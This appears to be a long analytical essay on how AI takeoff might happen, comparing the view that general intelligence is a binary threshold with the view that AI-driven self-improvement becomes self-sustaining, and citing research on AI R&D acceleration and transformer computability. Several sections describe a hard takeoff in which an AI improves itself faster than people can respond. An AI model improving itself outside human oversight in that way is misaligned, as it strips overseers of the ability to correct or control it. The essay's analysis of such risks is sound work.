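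Like Hall, he does not expect the jump to general intelligence to set off an intelligence explosion. He told Sana that an AGI would be a person, and that he sees no reason why having more AGIs would be better than having more humans. When his interviewer suggested a billion minds as capable as his own, he said that two might be an advantage. He argued that people are valuable because they differ, and that a billion copies would all want the same job. He also argued that a faster AGI would only have a faster computer, which a human can buy too. That last point seems weak, because owning a faster computer does not make a person think a thousand times faster.

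Deutsch's account of prehistory puts an even longer gap between the only known jump to general intelligence and its effects. He thinks *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals must already have been able to create explanations, since their technology was too complicated to have come from genes alone. On this account, creativity existed for hundreds of thousands of years, perhaps as many as two million, before it produced much. His explanation is that it evolved to help people work out what others were doing, so that they could learn the group's customs, and that they very rarely used it to improve things such as campfires.

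### A binary property and its critics

Thane Ruthenis, an AI safety researcher, argues for the premise that step 5 needs in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023). Ruthenis claims that a system either is an AGI or isn't, "with nothing in-between", and that a system short of AGI has no truly transformative abilities. If so, weaker machines can be as common as telephones without changing the world very much.

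On this account, general intelligence has two parts. One is the ability to build a mental model of anything, including abstractions one has just invented. The other is the ability to plan with whatever the model contains, without practising first. Suppose you lose all memory of noughts and crosses, then are told the rules and given an hour to think before playing a machine that moves at random. You would probably soon notice that the centre square is a good one to take, before playing a single game even in your head. A mind with only the first part would also know the rules, but would have to learn what to do with them by trial and error.

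Ruthenis did not think the language models of 2023 could do this. A model told that "vulpnftj" equals -1 and asked for 3 plus vulpnftj answers 2, though it has surely never seen that variable before. Ruthenis argues that training has given the model a huge tree of ready-made methods, from looking up a variable to doing mathematics in general, each with blanks for the prompt to fill in, so the model adapts only in ways that its training has prepared. In *A Bear Case* (2025), Ruthenis still expected that no known avenue of progress would be enough for AGI.

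In the 2023 essay, Ruthenis concedes that a tree of methods that kept growing would, in the limit, amount to full general intelligence. Ruthenis thinks this may be an extremely inefficient route, and that may well be true. But the concession is awkward for step 3, because it means that special-purpose skills can add up to general intelligence. The remaining dispute is about how efficiently they can do so.

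Ruthenis also accepts that a new general intelligence could be weak. The general component might have little computing power, or older habits might override it most of the time, much as instincts override people's conscious decisions. Modern humans, for example, hunted and gathered for thousands of years before they started a civilisation. Ruthenis nevertheless expects the weak stage to be short in AI. Language models already have enormous resources, so the first one to acquire the missing component might go from barely general to strongly superhuman within a few steps of a single training run. This prediction depends on how much spare computing power will be available then, so someone could accept that general intelligence is a binary property without accepting the prediction.

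One critic accepted that universality is binary but denied that anything dramatic follows. The critic argued that the complexity and generality of what a system has learned can rise smoothly, and that the system becomes universal when they pass a certain level. Similarly, a person who saves £10 a week can first afford a £200 bicycle in week 20. Having the bicycle is all or nothing, but the savings grew steadily, and how much the bicycle changes the person's life depends on how easily they could already get around.

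Ruthenis answered that the crossing is special because a universal system can build new ideas on its own earlier ideas, without waiting for experiments or further training. The critic agreed that this could be a new feedback loop, but said that AI would already be helping people to build better AI by then, and asked why the new loop should be so much stronger than the existing ones. Ruthenis replied that existing data may already contain far more than people have managed to get out of it, and gave the example of AI working out how proteins fold better than any hand-designed method. The example is fair, but that AI was a narrow one, so it also shows how much a machine can do without general intelligence.

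In the comments on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, another critic suggested that the line exists but is very low. Extremely simple systems can be computationally universal, but they aren't much use until somebody writes good programs for them. If minds are similar, machines might have crossed the line as early as the 1990s, and most of the progress would come from gradually accumulating knowledge and improving methods. Ruthenis thinks that if the general method were so simple, researchers would have found it last century and would now be using it for everything. Ruthenis argues that the method becomes useful only when combined with a rich model of the world, which early machines did not have.

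Defenders of this view disagree about where the line is. Hall suspected that it falls within the human population, somewhere around the level of a research scientist. In *Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?*, Ruthenis attributes general intelligence to practically all humans. Deutsch extends it to Neanderthals, whom Hall left out. There could still be a line, but if three people who believe in it place it so differently among humans and their relatives, they are unlikely to locate it more reliably in machines.

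### Byrnes and the missing ingredient

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to make future AI safe, put forward a version in 2025 that doesn't rely on an analogy with universal computers. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that people have and language models lack, and that more computing power and engineering will not supply it. His evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as more or less one learning method repeated throughout, compact enough for a small genome to specify. That method lets people learn farming, physics or the controls of a new robot without anyone redesigning their brains.

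Byrnes said, as an example, that language models could not write a business plan, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue, all without human help. Hardly any individual can do that either, but groups of people do it without outside help, and he did not think groups of language models ever would.

His forecast is much more abrupt than Hall's or Deutsch's. Once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, he expects superintelligence within two years, after zero to thirty person-years of further research. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train and run a human-level version. He expects the world just before this to look much like the present one, with better language models that people take for granted and complain about.

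Byrnes also uses this to answer Christiano, who argued that a slightly worse version always comes first and already matters. Byrnes agrees that there will be worse versions, but he expects few people to use them or pay for them. Language models became useful quickly because they imitated what people had written, while the new method would have to work things out for itself. For most of its development it would therefore be worse than existing language models. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting it to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that took very little more.

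The fast takeoff in this story depends on cheap training, spare hardware and competition from language models, any of which could turn out differently. Several readers doubted that the core is simple, since the brain has many parts besides the cortex and evolution may have tuned them in ways that take years to reproduce. Byrnes replies that a smooth takeoff needs some obstacle that is slow to remove and that he can't see one, but people often fail to see the obstacles in a technology that nobody has built yet.

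*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, supports him on speed. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but most of that time was spent building larger versions. The large computers now exist, so a laboratory that bet on a new method invented in 2030 could quickly train it at the scale of a human brain. The essay gives him less support on whether a new method is necessary. In the past, new methods proved useful once the old ones stopped improving with more computing power, and language models still seem to be improving that way.

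### What today's machines have to be

People who hold the universality view cannot call today's chatbots partly intelligent, so they describe them in other ways. Chatbots are imitators on Deutsch's 2011 account and stores of ready-made methods on Ruthenis's. Byrnes prefers to compare them to chess engines, since each new version of the program Stockfish easily beats the last but none is on its way to taking over the world. He thinks language models can likewise improve every year without ever acquiring what they lack, so in June 2026 he regretted having once used the word "plateau" for his view of them.

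One can reject the percentage without believing in a threshold. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues against ranking all minds on a single scale of intelligence. A machine may excel at many things and fail at something obvious, and that failure alone does not show that it lacks general intelligence.

Others say that machines are already generally intelligent. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports this argument by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen, who also call any exact threshold "inevitably arbitrary". In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the answer depends on what one means. They add that nobody can name the day on which computers began to play chess at a human level. A defender of the threshold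 could accept that language models have crossed it and keep steps 1 to 4. But step 5 would be hard to defend, because weak general machines would have been in wide use for some time before superintelligence.

A defender who says machines have not crossed the threshold has to explain how anyone would know if they did. Ruthenis admits that a weak AGI and a very good collection of special-purpose skills look much the same from outside. Asking a machine to invent a new field of science would settle the question, but Ruthenis thinks only a strongly superhuman machine could pass, and by then it would be too late for the test to help. Deutsch told Sana that he would look for the first sign of progress in a book or paper explaining what general intelligence is, not in a machine. But by his own account evolution produced general intelligence without any theory, so it is hard to see why engineers could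 not do so by accident.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a test in which a future GPT-8 solves quantum gravity and explains why it chose that problem and how it found the answer. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch said this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. The result would be compatible with his view that general intelligence is reached in one step, but if GPT-8 were a descendant of today's language models, he could hardly go on saying that they were heading in almost the opposite direction.

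## The feedback view: machines that improve machines as the turning point

Hall and Deutsch believed in a threshold for general intelligence, but neither expected the world to change abruptly when a machine crossed it. People who hold the feedback view instead think the turning point comes when each improvement in machines leads, on average, to more than one further improvement, so that the process sustains itself.

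### From atomic piles to the intelligence explosion

Turing (1950) compared minds with atomic piles, as people then called nuclear reactors, in answering Ada Lovelace's nineteenth-century objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. A machine limited in this way would respond to an idea as a piano string responds to a hammer, and then fall silent. Similarly, a neutron that enters a pile below a critical size causes a small disturbance, which dies away. In a larger pile, the disturbance can keep growing until it destroys the pile.

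Turing thought most human minds were below critical size, because an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A small proportion are above it and may reply with a whole theory, while animal minds seemed to him very definitely below it. He asked whether a machine could be above it but did not claim to have shown that one could, and he called such passages "recitations tending to produce belief". He was also writing about ideas that lead to other ideas within one mind, and a mathematician can have many such ideas without knowing how to build a better brain.

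In lectures he gave in 1949, John von Neumann considered whether machines can build machines more complex than themselves. Machine tools are more complicated than the parts they make, but the descendants of living things have become more elaborate over time. He concluded that machines above a minimum level of complexity can build more complex ones, in a process that can become explosive, while machines below it build only simpler ones. He guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts, if the parts are simple.

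Rocha (2025), in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, explains how such a machine would work. It carries a description of itself, a builder that makes whatever a description specifies, a copier that duplicates descriptions, and a controller that runs the builder and the copier. The builder makes the new machine, and the copier supplies it with its own description. Every later generation inherits any change to the description, so descendants can become more complex than their ancestors. Rocha notes that von Neumann thought copying alone was trivial, since crystals do it. The argument removes one reason for thinking that machines cannot improve on themselves, but it doesn't show how fast they would improve. Bacteria are presumably above the minimum complexity needed, and evolution took billions of years to get from them to people.

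The statistician Irving John Good, who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, suggested in a 1951 book review that a machine would probably go from being our intellectual inferior to our superior if it could do its own programming. His best-known version of the argument is the 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined it as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

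I don't think "unquestionably" is justified. A machine that designs machines better than anyone else can presumably design a better one, but the next gain may be smaller than the last. Suppose the first gain is 10 points on some scale and each later gain is four-fifths of the one before (10, 8, 6.4 and so on). The gains will never add up to more than 50 points, however long the machines continue. To get an explosion, Good has to assume something like what the philosopher David Chalmers called the "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence allows an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems the improved machines can design.

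### The reproduction factor

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) framed the feedback idea as a question about returns on investment, namely how much intelligence is gained by using intelligence to improve intelligence. He illustrated this with a number from reactor physics, but warned that he was not arguing by analogy.

The number is the reproduction factor, k, which here means how many further improvements one improvement brings about on average. Each of those brings about k more, so a single improvement leads in the end to

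1 + k + k² + k³ + …

improvements, counting itself. If k is below 1, the sum is 1/(1 − k). That comes to 2 when k is 0.5, to 10 when k is 0.9, and to 100 when k is 0.99. When k reaches 1 the sum has no limit. So a rise in k from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 8 improvements, a rise from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 90, and one more hundredth makes the total infinite. None of the individual improvements has to be any bigger than before.

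Yudkowsky's example is the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Fermi had calculated that the pile would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium bricks, so the team inserted neutron-absorbing rods to prevent this. They then pulled one rod out six inches at a time, and after each step the neutron level rose and then settled. Fermi ordered the rod pulled out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the level would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising more than 16,000-fold. The value of k, the average number of further fissions caused by each fission, was 1.0006.

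The reaction was slow enough to control only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late. Without those, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out, so it could grow only as fast as they emerged. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

In AI, the corresponding delay is the time between one improvement and the improvements it leads to. If k is 1.1, the number of improvements per round doubles in about seven rounds. That takes about seven months if each round is a month of work on software, but more than twenty years if each round requires a new chip factory and lasts three years. This is why Yudkowsky's explosive case involves an AI that can rewrite its own software or get more computers without waiting for new factories.

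### Three kinds of growth

A chain of separate improvements is easy to picture, but a growth equation is more convenient for describing ability over time:

dA/dt = cA^p

Here A is the machines' ability, dA/dt is the rate at which it grows, and c is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent p determines how strongly present ability affects further progress. Each doubling of ability takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones take:

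| p | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 16 years | 512 years | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 4 years | 23 years | no limit |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | no limit |
| 1.5 | 8 months | 3 months | 16 days | 3.4 years |
| 2 | 6 months | 23 days | 17 hours | 2 years |

When p is 0, ability does not speed up progress, so ability rises by the same amount every year. When p is 1, ability grows exponentially, like money at a fixed rate of interest. When p is above 1, each doubling of ability takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. No real machine becomes infinitely able, so something the equation leaves out, such as a physical limit, must slow growth before then, though possibly long after people have lost track of what is happening.

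For research, p depends on two opposing effects. Better machines do more research per year, but the next discovery may be harder than the last. Suppose machines do all the research, and doubling their ability doubles the amount they do. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the last, it takes three-quarters as long, so p is about 1.4 and progress speeds up without limit even though ideas get harder to find. If each requires three times as much, it takes one and a half times as long, so p is about 0.4 and this runaway speedup doesn't happen.

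Yudkowsky described three futures that would follow from different returns. In the "intelligence fizzle", people can build an AI as clever as von Neumann, but the easy discoveries have already been made and millions of copies achieve little more than one. In the "intelligence combustion", AI gradually takes over more of the thinking in the economy, and growth accelerates slowly enough to give people some chance to react. He attributed roughly this view to Robin Hanson, who had predicted that the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year. In the "intelligence explosion", or hard takeoff, an AI improves itself faster than anyone can respond.

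### Why a smooth pace is no warning

The feedback view allows for an intermediate phase, even a long one. While k is below 1, machines can be cheap, popular and useful in research. When k is 0.5, they already double the number of improvements people would make on their own. Someone who holds this view can therefore agree with Knuth that partly intelligent machines will come first, and with Christiano that they will matter.

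It is harder to tell from the pace of progress how much of the phase is left. If one chain of improvements has a k of 0.99 and another has a k of 1.01, their totals after ten rounds are 9.6 and 10.5, counting the original improvement as the first. Nobody would notice that difference in real data. After 500 rounds, the first chain has almost stopped at a total of 99, while the second has reached about 14,400 and is still speeding up.

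Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar point in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website for their 2025 book. They accept that AI's progress on long tasks has roughly followed a smooth exponential curve but do not find this reassuring. Bacteria that double every hour take a day or two to become visible in a dish, then cover it within hours. A reactor's k also rises smoothly from just below 1 to just above it, without the neutrons hitting any harder. Yudkowsky and Soares think a feedback loop in which AIs build smarter AIs is one of several ways AI could cross a threshold, and they admit that nobody knows how far away any of these thresholds is.

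Fermi had a warning because he understood neutrons well enough to calculate k. His team could not have got the same warning by extrapolating from past neutron levels. Nobody has a theory of AI research as good as Fermi's theory of uranium, but people can still look for evidence about how much each improvement helps with the next. Most objections to the feedback view are reasons to expect that help to be small.

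### Do ideas get too hard to find?

Yudkowsky's essay *Staring into the Singularity* offered a simple model in which people double the speed of computers every two years until computers can do the work themselves. The first doubling by computers takes two years, but the next takes one year because the designers now think twice as fast. The one after that takes six months, and so on, so computing power becomes infinite four years after the computers take over. This is the equation above with p equal to 2.

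Hanson criticised the model in 1998, in one of the posts by Finney and colleagues discussing Vinge's ideas. He argued that if progress in computers depended on humanity's total thinking power, doubling times should have shortened as the population tripled after 1930. If it depended on the number of hardware researchers, doubling times should have shortened as that number grew over the previous half-century. As far as he knew, they had not shortened in either case, though he asked whether anyone had figures. He also doubted that twice as many researchers would halve the next doubling time, or that a large number of researchers could have advanced computing much in 1700.

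Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the model only as an introduction to positive feedback, and that it left out improvements in the quality of thought. Damien Sullivan, another participant, pointed out that the loop already existed. Engineers used each generation of chips to design the next, and probably could not have designed the current chips without the earlier ones. He could see why this would make growth exponential, but not why growth would be explosive.

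Hanson's evidence counts heavily against a p of 2, but it does not show that p is below 1. Suppose that over forty years the number of chip researchers doubles four times while chip speed doubles twenty times, always at the same pace. Research has become harder, because keeping up that pace takes more and more people, but each doubling of the workforce has still been enough for five doublings of chip speed. If the chips themselves did the research, the workforce would double every time their speed doubled, five times as often as the pace requires, and progress would accelerate. Whether progress would accelerate therefore depends on how fast the technology grows compared with the research effort, which a constant doubling time alone does not show.

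This reply assumes that extra thinking can replace everything else that goes into research, and that returns will continue as before. In the argument for Yudkowsky's fizzle, returns diminish sharply because, for many problems in computer science, equal gains in performance require exponentially more computing power. If 1,000 units of work produce 3 units of improvement and each further unit takes ten times as much work, putting those 3 units back into the work produces only about another 0.001. Returns this poor would stop the loop almost immediately. But they would also have stopped people, who have kept discovering things for centuries without being able to enlarge their brains. So the argument cannot apply to research in general, though it may apply to the last stretch before some limit.

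### Computers and experiments

The other main objection is that thinking is only part of AI research. Researchers also have to test their ideas by training models, which takes computers and time. Suppose a project consists of 50 days of thinking and 50 days of experiments. If AI makes the thinking a hundred times faster, the project still takes 50.5 days. Research is then almost twice as fast, and speeding up the thinking further won't help much.

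A believer in the feedback view can answer that better thinkers waste fewer experiments. If they need half as many, the same project takes about 25 days. More efficient algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. This helps less if researchers have to test their ideas on the largest models, which need more computing power as the field advances. Davidson and Houlden thought that software alone would probably bring a large acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026) summarises a newer model of whether such feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham wrote the summary for the *Notes* of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

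In July 2026 METR published a test of how well AI does this kind of research. The test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which volunteers try to train a language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. According to The Decoder's report on the test, METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed takes about $2,500 worth of human work, most of it spent on ideas that fail. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve a version that was already highly optimised. The two best gained about 1% and 1.5%.

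METR also estimated the budget above which people are better value than AI. It ranged from nothing to $3,300, depending on the model, so even the best of these models was worth using only for small improvements. The models started after the easy gains had been made, and newer ones may do better. METR (2026) warns that agents may solve "textbook" problems well without being able to contribute to the highly optimised algorithms that leading companies use. Good results on easier problems would therefore not show that AI can improve those algorithms. The speedrun also covers only part of the feedback loop, since it does not measure whether a better training method produces AI that is better at finding the next one.

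### Faster progress or feedback?

Progress in AI can speed up without any feedback if companies buy more computers, hire more people or have a good idea without AI's help. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, April 2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of ability. Epoch AI, a research group, attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Such an important change in method would be expected to speed up progress whether or not AI had helped to develop it.

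The same problem affects the data in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in November 2026. The data concern pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Pachocki reports how well OpenAI's models predict text they have not seen, in this case the company's own code. The measure is log-perplexity, or loss, and lower is better. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (the basis of the original ChatGPT), 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that the models gave to the correct next piece of text rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

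Plotted over time, the losses show a steep acceleration in 2026. But the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI made most of its progress in that time by other means, including reasoning, which this measure does not capture. The earlier pace was therefore unusually slow, which makes the later one look more dramatic. Mowshowitz also says that a change in how OpenAI divides text into pieces may have distorted the results. He mentions, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape of the curve is an artefact.

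Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted by Mowshowitz, described a feedback loop in which clever ideas lower the loss, a lower loss means a better model, and better models are better at coming up with clever ideas. The published curve shows the loss but not where the ideas came from. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only a smaller part to automation, though he says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. So the data show much faster progress, and OpenAI's own account suggests that feedback explains some of the change, but not most of it.

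Pachocki thinks this could change suddenly. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before groundbreaking results began to come one after another. He thinks a rapid series of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, because people in that field have also missed simple ideas for years. If he is right, k could rise abruptly even while the loss keeps falling smoothly.

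Measurements of individual researchers bear more directly on the question, but they are hard to interpret. METR found that the models of early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down, but newer data in its *February 2026 progress report* suggest a material speed-up. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has said that its contributors now add eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, if so, coding agents alone must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, on standard economic assumptions. Even then, those researchers may have to wait for the same computers as before.

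The most direct evidence comes from METR's investigation inside Anthropic, which Mowshowitz describes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) METR estimated that abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI's own work was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. It observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version, so outsiders cannot check the analysis most relevant to the objections above.

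I would count this as evidence of feedback, because METR tried to separate AI's contribution from everything else, but it is not evidence that the process can sustain itself. If the pace has doubled and AI caused between half and all of the increase, AI accounts for between a quarter and a half of current progress. Its share would be one half if k had settled at 0.5, and the pace would then stay at twice the old level. Its share would also be one half one round after k had reached 1. Suppose people produce one improvement per round, and each improvement leads to one more in the next. The second round then has two improvements, half of them due to feedback. The third has three, the fourth has four, and the pace keeps rising.

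## What the theory of computation says about partial generality

The feedback view depends on a number that nobody can yet measure well. The universality view starts from an exact mathematical property of computers and supposes that general intelligence behaves the same way. Theorists have known for decades how little a machine needs to have this property, and they know a good deal about whether there are intermediate cases.

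### How little it takes to be universal

A Turing machine consists of a finite table of rules and a tape that never runs out. At each step, the machine reads one symbol on the tape and looks up the rule for that symbol and the machine's current "state", which is one of a fixed list of internal settings. It then writes a symbol, moves one square left or right, and goes into its next state. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which nearly all computer scientists accept although it is not a theorem, for any step-by-step procedure there is a Turing machine that can carry it out.

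A Turing machine U is universal if it can imitate all the others. For any machine T and any input x, there must be a mechanical way to write a description of T and x on U's tape so that U then produces whatever T would have produced from x, or runs for ever if T would have. Universality, defined this way, has no degrees, so a machine that can imitate most others but not all of them is not universal.

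One of the simplest known universal systems is Rule 110, which operates on a row of cells that each contain 0 or 1. All the cells update at once. A cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, unless the cell and both its neighbours are all 1. Otherwise it becomes 0. Starting from a single 1 in a row of zeros, the next four rows contain 11, 111, 1101 and 11111. A child could do this with a pencil, yet Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (Neary and Woods, 2011) explains that the proof requires a particular pattern that repeats without end on both sides of the input.

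Universal Turing machines can also be tiny. With two symbols, the smallest that Neary and Woods list has 15 states, so its rule table has 30 entries. Machines with two symbols and two or three states cannot be universal, at least if one rule must halt the machine. When Neary and Woods wrote, nobody knew whether any of the sizes in between was enough. Six states are enough if the blank part of the tape may contain a repeating pattern, as with Rule 110. So even this exact threshold depends on what counts as a blank tape.

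Apart from their limited memory, ordinary computers have been universal since about 1950. For decades they could run payrolls but could not hold a conversation. If computational universality were the threshold for general intelligence, those early machines would have had it. Universality did arrive in one step, which fits the universality view, but what people could do with universal machines then improved for seventy years as they wrote better programs and built faster hardware.

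### What a language model can compute

A language model is universal only if the right text could make it carry out any computation. Running on a universal computer is not enough, because a pocket-calculator app does that too and is no more universal than an adding machine.

Today's language models are transformers. A transformer passes text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer does a small calculation for every position in the text at the same time, using information from other positions. A longer text therefore requires more parallel calculations but no more sequential steps.

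This makes a single pass resemble a circuit of fixed depth, a network of simple gates whose paths from input to output don't get longer as the input grows. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what is known about the comparison. The problems such circuits can solve using only AND, OR and NOT gates form a class called AC⁰. Adding gates that compute whether most of their inputs are 1 gives a larger class, TC⁰. A transformer that stores its numbers with a fixed number of bits stays within AC⁰ in a single pass, so on long enough inputs it cannot reliably tell whether more than half the symbols are 1. If the number of bits can grow slowly with the length of the input, the transformer can do this but stays within TC⁰.

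Suppose somebody hides a ball under one of five cups and then gives a long list of swaps. Anyone who takes the swaps one at a time can easily follow the ball. A transformer that has to answer in one pass probably can't do it for lists of every length, but this limit depends on an unproved conjecture. Theorists have proved that AC⁰ is smaller than TC⁰, but not that TC⁰ is smaller than PTIME, the class of problems a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

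Models do better if they write out intermediate steps and read them back, which researchers call "chain of thought". *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the improvement depends on the number of steps. In the table below, n is the length of the input.

| Written steps | Steps if n is 1,000 | What a transformer can then do |
|---|---|---|
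| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | About 10 | At most what a computer can do with working memory for a few counters |
| About n | About 1,000 | Anything that needs only a fixed list of states, such as following the ball |
| Up to a fixed power of n | 1,000,000 for n² | Exactly the problems in PTIME |
| No limit | No limit | Anything a Turing machine can do |

In the proofs, the written steps replace the Turing machine's tape. Each step records what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To recover the symbol on the current square, the transformer adds up the past moves to get the machine's position, locates the last step when the machine was there, and reads what it wrote then.

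These results describe what a somewhat idealised transformer could do with ideal settings, which training may never find. Merrill and Sabharwal also point out that the number of steps needed to cover all of PTIME is probably impractical for a large model, and they found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help. Still, the table shows several levels of ability below universality, none of which was invented to make a point about intelligence. The same model moves up these levels when its user lets it write for longer.

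The bottom row has a practical counterpart. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, translated a universal machine with 15 states and two symbols into 2,027 rules for rewriting a string. At each step, the system reads the first two symbols of the string, looks up the rule for that pair, adds one or two symbols to the end, and deletes the first. They found a single prompt that made Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro apply every rule correctly. The model can therefore carry out any computation when it runs in a loop that feeds the growing string back to it.

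Of those rules, 2,011 add one symbol and 16 add two. Without the 16, the string could never get longer, since each turn also deletes a symbol. The system would then be a linear bounded automaton, a Turing machine that must work within the space its input takes up. Such a machine can do a great deal but is provably not universal. So there is a natural level just below universality, and the difference between the two here is memory that can grow, which few people would consider the essence of intelligence.

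Schuurmans and colleagues also proved that, in the same kind of loop, a language model can simulate any Turing machine even if it is only a table that gives the next symbol after each sequence of three symbols.

In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) first repeated the earlier result with Meta's Llama 4 and a shorter list of 1,857 rules. They then tested untrained networks, whose random weights they left unchanged. They trained only a translator, which turned the symbols of the rules into inputs for the network and turned its outputs back into symbols. Above a certain size, which depended on the design, the random networks applied all 1,857 rules correctly. This success partly depended on the translator, since training had fitted its choice of symbols to the network.

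Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes a model "programmable", meaning that people can find a prompt that gets the computation they want, but does not give the model its computational power. They infer that trained models' failures at planning or mathematics can't be caused by a built-in limit on what the models can compute. That follows for the idealised loop, but it is only mildly encouraging, because Rule 110 has no such limit either. If a random network is already universal, then nearly everything people value in a language model comes from some other property, one that training improves.

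Theorists also disagree about when a transformer counts as universal. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (June 2025) proves that a transformer of fixed size is universal if its context window, the stretch of text it can read at once, can grow. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves that a single fixed transformer with finite precision is not universal, because it cannot do arithmetic on inputs of unlimited length. Both results can be right if the papers idealise the machine differently.

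The practical difference may be very small. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) constructs transformers in which some numbers need more bits as the computation's length or memory grows, but only in proportion to the logarithm of its logarithm. For a trillion steps that is about five bits, give or take a constant factor, so a user would never notice which side of this line a model was on.

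### Between the simple and the universal

The universality view still has a respectable argument behind it, which is that systems may tend to be either simple or fully universal, with very little in between. Logicians have studied an exact version of that idea since the 1940s.

No computer can solve certain problems. The best known is the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will ever stop. If the program does stop, running it will eventually show this, but a program that is still running after a year might stop tomorrow or never. Logicians compare such problems by reduction. Problem A reduces to problem B if a computer that could look up any answer to B could solve A, in which case A is no harder than B.

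Many unsolvable problems are exactly as hard as the halting problem. In *Martin's Conjecture*, Montalbán gives two examples: deciding whether a string of symbols in an algebraic system cancels out to nothing, and deciding whether an equation has a solution in whole numbers. Neither problem mentions computers, but if we could always get the correct answer to either one, we could solve the halting problem.

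In 1944 the logician Emil Post asked whether there is a problem that no computer can solve but that is easier than the halting problem. He also required that a computer could list all the cases where the answer is yes. A computer can do this for the halting problem by running every program a little at a time and writing down the ones that stop. If no such intermediate problem existed, every unsolvable problem of this kind would be as hard as the halting problem.

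Twelve years later Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently showed that intermediate problems exist. Their method builds two lists of numbers, A and B, so that no program can use A to work out what is in B, or use B to work out what is in A. To make a program that tries to compute B from A fail, they pick a number not yet in B, say 17, and wait for the program to answer that 17 is not in B. If it does, they put 17 in B and from then on leave unchanged the part of A that the program read, so that its answer stays wrong. If it never gives that answer, they keep 17 out of B, and the program still fails.

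Defeating one program can undo the defeat of another, so the proof ranks the programs. When defeating one program undoes the defeat of a lower-ranked one, the proof starts again on the lower-ranked one with a new number. This happens only finitely many times for each program, so every program eventually fails. Neither list can be as hard as the halting problem. Answers to the halting problem would be enough to decide both lists, so if A were that hard, a program could use A to decide B, and every such program fails.

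Friedberg and Muchnik constructed these lists specifically to be intermediate, and Montalbán knows of no natural example strictly between the solvable problems and the halting problem. In *Part 1 of Martin's Conjecture for Order Preserving Functions*, Lutz asks why every unsolvable problem that comes up in mathematics is at least as hard as the halting problem, even though it is easy to construct ones that are not. Martin's conjecture, which dates from the 1970s, would explain part of this. *Mathematical results related to the heuristic Principle of Computational Equivalence* (Spector, 2020) cites a 1975 result by Alistair Lachlan that also rules out the most uniform ways of constructing an intermediate example.

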